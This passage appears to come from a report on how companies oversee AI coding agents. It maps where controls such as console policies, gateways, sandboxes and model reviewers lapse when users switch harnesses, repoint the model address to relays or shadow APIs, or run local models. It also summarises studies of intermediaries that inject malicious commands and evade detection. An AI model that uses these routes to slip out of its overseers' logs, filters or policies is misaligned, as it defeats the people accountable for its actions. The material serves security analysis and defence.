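Cowork is a mode of the Claude desktop app that analysts, marketers and managers use as well as programmers. It runs on Claude Code, but its sessions never request the policy from the web console, even if the user signs in with a company account. A policy set only in the console therefore covers Claude Code sessions but not Cowork sessions. Cloud sessions have the opposite gap, since they run on machines in Anthropic's data centre, where a rule that exists only on the user's laptop doesn't apply.

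The row for Cowork in a virtual machine involves a trade-off. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that separates the agent from the rest of the laptop, and a company may require one to reduce the harm an agent can do. But the device's managed settings don't exist inside it, so the company loses its detailed rules in exchange for isolation. That may be a good exchange for a finance team working on a few copied spreadsheets, but it could be a bad one if the lost rules would have stopped the agent from using an outside service.

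Companies that run cloud sessions on their own infrastructure can close some of these gaps by placing a settings file in the system image from which each session starts. Claude Tag reads that file. Ordinary cloud sessions also read it, but by default only if the server has delivered no policy.

Strict rules can also block legitimate work. If a company configures Claude Code to apply only managed permission rules, Claude Code ignores the folder permissions that Cowork supplies for its own sessions. Claude may then be unable to save files in the folder the user chose until the administrator adds matching rules. A user who hits this problem halfway through a report has a reason to try another tool.

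Administrator settings can also fail to apply because of the account an agent uses, which is less noticeable. Anthropic treats a company's staff account and its account for buying model access by the request as separate organisations. An automated job that signs in with a key from the second account receives that account's settings, so if the administrator has configured only the staff account, the job runs without the staff policy.

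Some restrictions hold across these sessions because Anthropic's service applies them. When a Cowork user adds a plugin marketplace from a code repository through Anthropic's website or Cowork's customisation menu, the service checks it against the company's list, wherever the session runs. Owners can also disable cloud sessions for the whole organisation. These controls cover much less than a full policy, but they don't depend on a copy of the policy reaching the right machine.

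### How many developers use several tools

How much this matters depends on how often developers switch harnesses. Snyk, a security company, found that 43 per cent of developers had two or more AI coding environments and 37 per cent ran three or more (*What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk*, 2026). Canale and Soulis cite the 43 per cent figure.

Those two numbers imply that only 6 per cent ran exactly two tools, which is odd because one would expect more people to stop at a second. The scan may have counted tools that people had installed and largely forgotten, or several extensions within one editor. Snyk also sells a product for managing this problem, and its data included early adopters of that product. The 43 per cent is best read as a rough measure of how many developers have another harness installed, which is still useful because they could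 open it in seconds.

Survey results on tool use vary widely. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 39 per cent used Claude Code at work, while 31 per cent used it more than any other AI coding tool. That leaves 8 per cent who used Claude Code but relied more on another tool, so at least that many used more than one. The true share must be higher, because this figure excludes people who mainly use Claude Code but sometimes open another agent.

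Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, suggests a larger minimum overlap. Canale and Soulis quote its shares for the two leading coding agents as 66 per cent for Claude Code and 59 per cent for GitHub Copilot. These total 125 per cent, so at least 25 per cent of respondents used both if the two figures measure use among the same respondents.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) found that most of its more than 900 respondents used two to four AI tools. The respondents subscribe to a software engineering newsletter and chose to answer a survey about AI, so they are probably more interested in AI than average. Some of the tools may be chatbots rather than agents.

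In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 85 per cent of people with multiple specialised agents used them daily, against 54 per cent of those with a single agent. These figures are weak evidence of how many policies a company needs, because one harness can run many agents under one policy.

Together, the surveys suggest that at least a quarter of developers who use coding agents work with two or more products, and that most enthusiasts do. None of the surveys measures how often the second product lacks the first one's restrictions, and a company might have approved and configured both.

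Developers also switch tools over time, which a single survey doesn't show. In JetBrains' surveys, the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18 per cent in January 2026 to 39 per cent by the middle of the year, and Codex's share rose from 3 to 16 per cent. Cursor fell from 18 to 12 per cent over the same months, and Copilot fell from 29 to 21 per cent in a year. If its staff followed the general trend, a company that wrote rules for Cursor in late 2025 could have had a third fewer Cursor users by the middle of 2026.

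### Can one policy cover every harness?

One response is to write a policy once and translate it for each tool. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, generates the native files for seven coding tools from a single definition of an agent and its permissions.

Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public code repositories. About 10 per cent were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, which suggests that teams share these files with no record of who maintains them. Fewer than 1 per cent declared any limits on what the agent may do, compared with 33 per cent of the files that control GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha treats this comparison as only indicative, because the program that searched for such limits was unreliable and found just 31 genuine cases. Public repositories also don't include the policies that companies keep on their own devices.

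Rel(AI)Build relies on ordinary code rather than a model's judgement. It checks an agent's permissions when someone installs the agent, records changes in a log that reveals tampering, and uses the hooks in Claude Code and Cursor to block forbidden commands and file locations. Madatha deliberately introduced violations, and each mechanism caught those it was built to catch. The tests did not measure whether developers using the system had fewer incidents. The system's record of which files and tests satisfy each requirement is complete only if the agent reports its work.

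Translating administrator settings from one agent to another can introduce errors that are hard to see. In Claude Code, an empty list of permitted tool servers blocks any server that a user adds. In Gemini CLI's admin controls, an empty list lets the program use whatever servers the user has configured, unless the administrator has turned tool servers off altogether. Copying the empty list from Claude Code to Gemini CLI would therefore turn a ban into permission. Some rules have no equivalent to translate to, because a harness without a hook has nowhere to run the check.

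Another limit is that Rel(AI)Build supports only seven tools, while Canale and Soulis's catalogue contains 20 entries for command-line agents, AI editors and agents that run inside editors. New products appear every few months, and nobody will write a translation for a colleague's private script.

Another approach is to have the program that hosts the agents enforce the administrator's settings. JetBrains advertises JetBrains Central as a single place to manage agents across tools and environments, although its announcement reports no tests of what the product can enforce. An editor that starts Claude Code can already pass it restrictions through the editor's own managed settings, and a company can choose to combine these with its policy. Anthropic warns that the host's permissions can then take effect along with its restrictions, unless the company also turns on the relevant locks. A host's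 rules apply only to the sessions it starts, so the same agent in a separate terminal would not receive them.

Both approaches are useful for people who stay within the supported tools, because they keep rules consistent and spare administrators from writing the same ban in seven formats. They remain voluntary in Kaptein and colleagues' sense, because a user can still open a tool that never reads the policy. If every major vendor adopted a common standard, the problem would shrink, but the standard would still work only in harnesses built to follow it.

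Reducing the number of tools may be more practical than translating settings between them. In a survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel, more than half of respondents said their organisation had at least partly standardised on fewer AI tools, although 81 per cent used multiple models. A company with two approved harnesses can learn how each one fails and test both after every update, but it will still have no policy for a third harness that somebody installs.

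## What is lost when a tool is pointed at a different model address?

A developer can keep the approved harness and still avoid part of the company's oversight by changing the model address. Most agents allow this with a single setting, according to Canale and Soulis. Checks at the old address no longer apply to the session, but checks on the laptop and in the systems the agent acts on generally continue. In Claude Code, however, changing the address can also stop the tool from fetching the company's policy.

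### Why users can choose the address

Organisations differ in which model providers they accept, partly because of cost, purchasing rules and limits on where their data may go. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where scientists use coding agents to run large computations. The agents can use a commercial service, a university's own gateway or a local model. In the public version, a shared gateway sends requests first to open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on academic clouds, and to a commercial provider only if all of those fail. By default, prompts therefore go to academic machines, and an outage at one host doesn't stop anyone's work.

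Companies also use this option to install their own gateways, which is why changing the address can remove one.

Changing the model address would affect some controls on the Pegasus platform more than others. The shared gateway has a filter that looks for prompt injections and removes access tokens from requests. Users can use their own key for a model provider, and requests sent directly to that provider would presumably skip the filter. But the agent would still submit computing jobs under the user's identity and, by default, have to ask before submitting one. The platform's chat software would also still report each user's consumption, because it collects those figures itself.

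### What happens to each control

The table shows how changing the model address usually affects a coding agent's controls, assuming the developer keeps the same harness and computer.

| Control | After the address changes |
|---|---|
| The gateway's log, content filter, model list and spending limit | Lost for that session |
| Policy that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's server | Lost if the new address isn't Anthropic's own |
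| Policy stored on the device | Kept |
| Fixed permission rules in the harness | Kept |
| Review of the agent's actions by a model | Still runs, but the review requests may go to the new address too |
| Sandbox around the agent's commands | Kept |
| The old provider's refusals, monitoring and data terms | Replaced by the new provider's, if it has any |
| Permissions in the code repository or database | Kept |

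A session loses all the gateway's functions at once because they act only on requests that pass through it. The spending limit still exists, for example, but the session is billed to another account, which may belong to the developer, or to the company if the developer is still signed in. Anthropic says that if someone changes only the address, requests sent there still use a saved Claude login as the credential. This is useful when a company gateway passes the login on to Anthropic, but it would give the login to an unknown intermediary if the address belonged to one.

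Whether a company's list of approved models still applies after a change of address depends on where the list is set. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can restrict models through their account, but Anthropic says those restrictions don't apply to sessions on Amazon Bedrock and other cloud platforms. Claude Code can also enforce a model list itself, along with a cap on a model's reasoning effort. Anthropic says the cap holds on every provider because Claude Code applies it before sending each request. The list is weaker after a change of address because it controls only which model Claude Code requests, and an intermediary can accept a request for an approved model and pass it to a different one.

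The sandbox stays in place, but it restricts the commands the agent runs, not the harness's own requests to a model. A company could therefore limit those commands to a short list of approved sites while the harness sends its prompts to an address that isn't on the list.

The provider's safeguards can change even if the same model answers. Anthropic states that data retention and compliance rules depend on the provider. It also promises not to train on code or prompts from its business plans, but that promise doesn't bind a reseller. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an intermediary typically forwards requests using credentials from its own pool of provider accounts. The original provider may still refuse a dangerous request, but it can't directly connect that request to the developer's employer.

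### When the company's policy disappears too

Claude Code fetches an organisation's server-delivered policy only over a direct connection to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not request the policy if a developer has set a different model address or chosen a cloud provider.

Suppose a company uses Anthropic's web console to deliver both its gateway's address and a rule against reading password files. If a developer on a new laptop has already set a different address, Claude Code doesn't fetch the company's policy, so the laptop receives neither the gateway address nor the rule. The administrator can't fix this from the console, because Claude Code wouldn't fetch the correction either.

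Storing only the gateway's address on the laptop still leaves the session without the console's rules, because Claude Code decides whether to request the policy before it applies the stored address. The session does go through the gateway, so the gateway's log could look normal while the agent runs with fewer restrictions than the company intended.

This can happen even if no developer wants to avoid oversight. Anthropic says that developers can enter the gateway's address themselves if their company has no way to distribute settings. A company that has them do this while relying on the console for its rules may lose those rules by installing the gateway, although Claude Code's diagnostics report the skipped request.

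Anthropic's main remedy is to store the whole policy on the device, so that the permission rules apply whichever model address the tool uses. A company can also run Anthropic's gateway software, which delivers the policy to developers when they sign in. To require this sign-in, administrators have to put the setting on the device, because Claude Code ignores it when it comes from a server.

Administrators can also restrict Claude Code to a list of allowed providers. If the list contains only the company's gateway, Anthropic says Claude Code refuses a session pointed anywhere else, including at Anthropic directly or at the developer's own proxy. Without this restriction, a developer who bypasses the gateway can run a session without a log.

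The list causes a problem for companies whose staff also use Cowork. When a user is signed in with a Claude account, a Cowork session on their machine counts as going to Anthropic. Claude Code refuses that session unless the administrator adds Anthropic to the list, but adding it means other sessions can go straight to Anthropic, bypassing the gateway. Older releases of Claude Code don't support the list, so companies also have to keep their installations up to date.

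These remedies work only inside Claude Code. A company can make another address less useful by keeping its provider keys on the gateway, but a developer with a private account wouldn't need those keys.

### Where else a request can go

Some alternative addresses belong to large companies with contracts and published terms. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to models from several developers. Inference platforms such as Groq and Together AI run open-weight models on their own machines. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer models from many providers through one address. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, report that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

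Others are relays, which pass requests to a provider from their own domain names. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries for model endpoints, but a new relay can appear under any name, so an organisation that tries to ban addresses one by one will probably always lag behind the new ones.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a less accountable part of this market, which it calls shadow APIs. An API (application programming interface) lets programs send requests to a model. Shadow APIs sell access to well-known models using the seller's own credentials, work around the provider's regional restrictions and don't document where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and gateways that use the customer's own key. People buy from these sellers because official access can be expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable in their country.

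Zhang and colleagues examined papers from two machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that 21 of the 92 projects whose code called a language model used at least one shadow API. Searching more widely, they found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper, so customers might have had nobody to ask what had happened to their old prompts.

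### Whether resellers supply the model they advertise

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in detail. They compared answers from 24 of the services' endpoints with known patterns from particular models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

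Some endpoints produced less harmful output than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. A company that chose a model partly for its refusals couldn't rely on getting the same refusals through these services.

More recently, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They asked each relay a set of factual and reasoning questions five times and compared the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large would arise about 7 per cent of the time if price made no difference, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive but not strong.

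Some of the gaps were large. One cheap relay answered 41 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. Added instructions or different refusal rules can also lower accuracy, so a low score doesn't prove that a relay substituted another model. In the second round, another relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests for Claude Opus 5, compared with one refusal from the official service.

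A relay can also pass the test while substituting some answers. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and their test detected the substitution in only 4 per cent of simulations. A good result may not last either. When they repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later, one relay's accuracy on GPT-6 Astra had dropped from about the official level to 25 percentage points below it.

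Another finding matters more for oversight of agents: four relays returned tool calls even though the request had told the model not to use tools. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and none in the second round. The testers' software didn't execute them, but a harness that assumed the model had obeyed might have.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official service did for the same request. The relays may have added hidden instructions or counted differently, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which. If they added instructions, neither the developer nor the company would know what the agent had been told.

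### How an intermediary can take over an agent

An intermediary decrypts each request before passing it on, so it can read the prompt, the files the agent includes and the results of its tools. It can also change the model's answer before the harness receives it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no provider offers a cryptographic check that would let the harness detect the change. For a coding agent, the altered answer may contain a command that the harness then runs with the developer's permissions.

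Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid intermediaries and 400 free ones. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen services used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two tried to avoid discovery. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one started tampering only after 50 requests, and another tampered only with sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking.

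Wu and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible, because if 9 in every 428 intermediaries inserted malicious code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose services that accepted ordinary card or PayPal payments. They sent separate requests without running any tools, so a service that inserts code only during autonomous sessions would not have done so in their tests.

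A customer who trusts one intermediary may still depend on others, because intermediaries can pass requests to each other and the harness has only the first address. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by setting up poorly secured decoy services. Other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

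To examine what happens after an intermediary alters a model's answer, Fu and colleagues built SIDEL, a test system that recorded ordinary sessions and replayed them with one malicious action inserted. They wrote 400 such actions, covering harmful commands, deliberate bugs, theft of private data and compromised software packages. They ran each action in three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. The insertions ranged from replacing the model's whole answer to regenerating it so that the malicious step appeared to fit the task.

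Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the insertions when they ran with few or no approval requirements. More cautious modes also failed. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it relies on instructions to the model, which have no effect on a command that the intermediary adds afterwards. Modes in which a model reviews each action failed because the review requests went through the same intermediary. Changing the address can therefore undermine a safeguard that depends on a model's judgement, even if it appears to belong to the harness.

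Some local permissions can still help. When Fu and colleagues added a fixed list of permitted websites and software packages, it stopped between 31 and 44 per cent of the malicious actions. This check was written as ordinary code and continued to work, although it could recognise only some kinds of harm. They left out the mode in which a person approves each action, so they didn't test whether a careful developer would notice the malicious ones. They also don't explain why a Claude Code mode meant for accepting file edits let every inserted shell command through.

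A separate reviewing model did somewhat better when the testers contacted it directly instead of through the intermediary. It stopped between 39 and 64 per cent of malicious actions, depending on the model and the type of insertion. But some of the actions it blocked were harmless, with a share of 9 to 14 per cent for the best reviewer on this measure and 41 to 53 per cent for the worst. This arrangement needs a second address that the developer doesn't change, and the company would have to protect it separately.

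Developers might not notice the tampering from the agent's work. The share of tasks completed successfully fell by between 1 and 7 percentage points after the insertion, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the agent's performance. The three tasks are too few to treat these rates as estimates for other workplaces, but they show that an agent can finish its assigned job and run a malicious command in the same session.

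A company's own gateway can also read and alter what passes through it. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, that collected credentials. But the company knows who operates its gateway and can inspect it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running intermediaries inside hardware that can prove what software it is running. That could make a reputable service easier to trust, but it won't help a developer who has picked a service that doesn't use such hardware.

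### How often people change the address to avoid a control

None of these studies measures how often employees change the model address to escape a log or filter. The 21 research projects that Zhang and colleagues found show that people do use unofficial services, but most of the authors in their wider sample worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted, and may never have had a company gateway to bypass.

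The audits of resellers examine the services, not customers' reasons for choosing them. Counting changed addresses on company laptops would give a better idea of how many sessions lose coverage, but it wouldn't show why developers changed them. A developer might have wanted a cheaper model, worked around an outage and forgotten to switch back, or not wanted the employer to read the prompts.

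## What oversight remains when the model runs on the user's own machine?

Switching to a local model also means changing the model address, in this case to one on the user's own computer. JetBrains' help page *Junie Local* (November 2026) describes one way to do this. An installer downloads a model and a program that runs it, and Junie, the company's coding agent, then sends its requests to a small server on the laptop.

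The model's answers never cross a network, so no provider, reseller or company gateway can read, log or change them. This removes the risk that a relay inserts commands or substitutes a cheaper model. The installer also verifies the downloaded files, so the user can be fairly sure which model is running. But the employer loses its record of the requests and any filter it applied to them.

| Control | With a local model |
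|---|---|
| Provider's account checks, usage monitoring and separate filters | Lost |
| Provider's power to cut off access | Lost once the user has the weights |
| Company gateway's log, filter and spending limit | Lost for requests to the model |
| Network log and egress control | No model traffic to see or block, but they still cover the tools' connections |
| Refusals trained into the model | Kept, unless the user alters the model |
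| Permission rules and sandbox in the harness | Kept if the user stays with the same harness |
| Review of the agent's actions by a model | Depends on where the reviewing model runs |
| Traces on the device | Increased, because the model files and local server leave new ones |
| Permissions in repositories, databases and other outside systems | Kept |

### What the provider can no longer do

Companies such as OpenAI and Google can monitor use, enforce safety rules and set prices because their models run in data centres they control (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Local AI Governance*). They lack this control when a model runs on the user's machine. JetBrains' *Junie Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac* advertises the local version as free, with no registration or payment card, so the company has no account to check or suspend. The model also works without an internet connection. If a cloud provider finds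 a dangerous flaw in a model, it can change the model for every customer at once, but a downloaded copy keeps the flaw until its user replaces it.

Prices also limit what agents do. A spending cap will eventually stop a cloud agent that is stuck in a loop, whereas a local agent can continue all night for the cost of electricity. JetBrains presents this as an advantage, since developers can hand over long, repetitive jobs that they wouldn't have paid for. But an unattended local agent may also take many more actions before anyone looks at them.

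If a developer trained a model to refuse certain requests, the downloaded weights include that behaviour. But Sokhansanj points out that users can train an open model further or change its standing instructions, so an employer can't rely on the model's refusals on a machine the employer doesn't control. Cloud providers may also run separate filters on requests and answers, and these don't come with the weights.

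### What the agent still needs from outside

A local agent can edit or delete files on the laptop without a network connection, but the controls on a shared repository or company database still apply when the agent pushes code or changes data there.

JetBrains says that no code leaves the machine, which is true of requests to the model but not necessarily of the agent's tools. If Junie connects to a tool server that searches the web, the search query may contain text from a confidential file. A company that approves local models to protect its data therefore has to restrict the tools too.

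An agent that runs on a local model may be easier to restrict than one that uses a cloud model. An agent that uses a cloud model needs internet access, so the company has to decide which addresses to leave open. With a local model, the company can block all of the agent's outside connections, and the agent can still do much of its work.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether somebody can run a model locally depends mainly on memory. A model's parameters, or weights, are the values it learns in training. The memory they need is roughly their number multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, which is two bytes at 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the values so that they take less space, and at 4 bits each parameter takes half a byte.

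| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| A model of 30 billion | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| A model of one trillion | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Model files are slightly larger than this calculation suggests, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. JetBrains lists Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model that Junie Local offers, at about 15 GB on a Mac and 16 GB on Windows.

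The computer also needs working memory. Much of it goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so that it doesn't have to process that text again. In a standard design, each token adds this many bytes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × values per head × bytes per value

A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 values per head and 2 bytes per value needs about 0.26 MB of cache per token. A session of 32,000 tokens would need 8.4 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens would need 26 GB. With the 15 GB of weights in a 30-billion-parameter model, the totals are about 23 GB and 41 GB. Long sessions are common because coding agents read many files. Some newer designs need much less memory, and Sokhansanj mentions methods that compress the cache.

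Suppose an office laptop has 16 GB of memory and the operating system, browser and editor use half of it. If another 2 GB goes to working memory, the remaining 6 GB can hold about 12 billion parameters at 4 bits. Junie Local's 27-billion-parameter models need a better machine. The help page lists 48 GB for a Mac, or an Nvidia graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory for Windows. The Windows figure looks tight for a 16 GB model file, and JetBrains' *Junie Local* product page lists 24 GB.

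These hardware requirements are falling quickly. When JetBrains launched Junie Local in August 2026, it ran only on Macs with an M5 chip and 64 GB of memory, which the company admitted was out of reach for many readers. About three months later, the help page listed support for the older M4 chip, Windows, and machines with less memory.

A model that fits in memory may still be slow, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights of a model like Qwen3.6-27B to produce each token. A laptop that can read 100 GB of memory per second would produce fewer than seven tokens a second with a 15 GB model. JetBrains roughly doubled the speed by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. But it found that a coding agent spends most of its time reading files, so faster writing solves only part of the problem.

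### Why the largest open models need a server

A trillion-parameter model needs far more memory than an office laptop has. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. An online model gallery labels Amazon Ergo 1.1T-A55B, meaning that 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the computation, but the other parameters still have to be stored. Sokhansanj explains that users can keep part of such a model in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than graphics card memory, and reports that heavily quantised versions of the large model DeepSeek-R1 ran on high-end consumer machines. Even at 3 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take 375 GB.

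Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models will rent a server or pay a company that hosts them, because few own enough hardware to run them. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB of memory. It could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits with 140 GB left for working memory, while Kimi K3 would need three such servers. Renting or using a hosting company restores some oversight, because the host can cut off the customer's account and the requests cross the employer's network again.

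### How capable are open models?

JetBrains tested Qwen3.6-27B on its own private coding benchmark. The model scored 29.5, plus or minus 2.5 points, compared with 29 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 33 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The cloud models did a limited amount of reasoning before answering, while the local model did none. Both cloud models came out in August or September 2025, so by this measure a model running on a powerful laptop was about a year behind the leading cloud models when Junie Local launched. JetBrains tuned the model and Junie to work together, and the same model may do worse in another harness.

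JetBrains says that most users wouldn't notice the difference in everyday work but would on complex architectural reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes a comment that gives a similar impression. Georgi Gerganov, who created the llama.cpp software for running models locally, used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small, mundane maintenance tasks, on high-end machines and with a heavily stripped-down version of the Pi harness.

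The largest open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

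Other measures show a longer gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla advocates open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

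How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the longer gap may be a better guide to performance on a company's own code. Barry's estimate for cybersecurity skills, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls between the two ranges.

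A developer therefore gives up several months of progress by moving to a rented open model, and perhaps a year by moving to a laptop model. That is a good reason to stay with the approved service for difficult work, but the loss may hardly matter for renaming functions or filling gaps in tests. An agent doing such routine work can still read passwords or customer records.

### How many developers run local models?

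Good figures on local use are hard to find. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla, 79 per cent of developers adding AI features to their applications used open models, and 71 per cent used closed ones. Only 51 per cent of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. These figures don't separate laptops from rented servers, and they cover models inside the developers' products, which may differ from the agents they use to write code.

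In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian infrastructure operators. The unapproved AI use they described mostly involved public tools, and none reported agents. This is weak evidence that local agents were rare there, because a manager would have had little chance of noticing one.

Local use is also harder to measure. A cloud provider can count its active users through telemetry, but JetBrains says Junie Local uses the network only for the download. Download counts are a poor substitute, since some people try a model once and others copy it to several machines. The hardware requirements suggest that people who run a capable coding agent on a laptop are still a minority. JetBrains says plenty of people had connected Junie to local models before it launched its own version, but it gives no number.

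### Governing agents without a central provider

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) raised the problem of agents without a central provider before laptop models could do much useful coding. The researchers wanted governments and others to know where, why and how people use agents, and who uses them. They considered identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. Most of this would naturally fall to the deployer, the company that runs an agent and offers it to users. But people who run downloaded agents have no separate deployer, and a malicious user might run an agent this way to avoid detection.

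They suggested two other points of control. Companies that rent out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask the customers running them for proof that they monitor their agents. Providers of tools and services could accept only agents that meet certain conditions. A bank, for example, might refuse an agent without an identifier from a trusted deployer.

Going by the memory figures, the first proposal could cover somebody who runs Kimi K3 or thousands of agents at once, because they will probably need rented servers. The company that owns the servers can see the demand, although it may not know what the agents are doing. It can't see a 27-billion-parameter model running on a laptop. If small models keep improving, more useful work will be done out of its sight. One reason to expect this improvement, which Sokhansanj describes, is that developers can train small models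 on the output of larger ones.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) would give computing providers a larger role. It proposes signed licences that authorise a deployed agent to use computing power, with affected groups helping to decide which deployments to allow. The licences work only if someone can measure the computing power and withhold it. A cloud company can do both, but a laptop's owner controls the hardware, so a licence would have little effect there unless the chip or operating system enforced it. The paper proposes the licences for particular uses, including high-impact deployments for which a regulator requires authorisation, rather than as a general solution.

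Control by tool providers works better against agents running on a user's laptop, because it doesn't depend on where the model runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes open environments in which agents have no central authority and the only common rules are those that the shared infrastructure enforces. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get around this control by using a website as a person would, instead of connecting through the interface meant for software. A service could then ask for proof of identity before a risky action, but agents may learn to forge it. Chan and colleagues expected many users to choose the official interfaces anyway because they are more convenient. That is plausible for a developer who wants to finish a job, but less so for somebody trying to hide an agent.

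Stopping a local agent is also harder for outsiders. A cloud provider can stop answering an agent that uses its model, but when the model runs locally, only the user or someone else with control of the machine can shut the agent down. An outside service can only refuse the agent's next request. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may fail with agents, especially when their actions are irreversible.

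These controls also have drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies supply most computing power, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, users might have to put up with intrusive logging or an agent that works poorly in their language. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori because the language has no commercial market. Strict certification rules for agents could burden small projects like this one far more than large AI companies.

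Chan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for services with serious risks, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. Courts could also consider whether a user followed the standards when deciding who is liable for harm. Sokhansanj likewise proposes legal protection for people who run local AI responsibly. Courts can hold a user liable even when there is no provider, but only after the harm and only if somebody can trace the agent to that user.

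Governments could also restrict the release of open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. A ban could slow the supply of new models, but it would not remove copies that people already have.

### When a local model is the approved choice

Many employers have good reasons to choose a local model themselves. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used local models to remove identifying details from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud provider's logs could expose confidential communications with clients. JetBrains argues that software teams working under confidentiality agreements don't have to assess a provider's data policy if no provider receives the code.

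Local models also help people with poor connections. UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* gives the example of a field worker who needs guidance where a cloud model may be slow or unavailable. Sokhansanj adds that activists can use local models without exposing their prompts to a company or a state. The main benefit for these users is that there is no central log, though this also deprives an employer's auditors of a record they could check.

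An employer that bans every local model could push employees to do confidential work on services that receive the data. If the company approves a local model instead, it can specify the harness and model version, store the permission rules on a managed device and limit the agent's connections. It can also keep a log of the agent's actions while the prompts stay on the laptop, if the harness records those actions and sends the record to the company.

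A company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers. This keeps the data under the company's control, lets it put a gateway in front of the model, and allows one server to serve staff whose laptops have only 16 GB of memory. The company has to buy and maintain the hardware, which is manageable for a 30-billion-parameter model but expensive for Kimi K3. Developers may still prefer an outside model if they find the company's too weak.

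## How many people use AI at work outside approved tools?

In the best-known surveys, the share of employees who use unapproved AI tools at work ranges from about a quarter to nearly 60 per cent, and one puts it at 80 per cent. The range is wide mainly because the surveys used different questions. They also mostly concern chatbots, so they don't show how many people use agents in ways that bypass their employer's monitoring.

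### What the surveys counted

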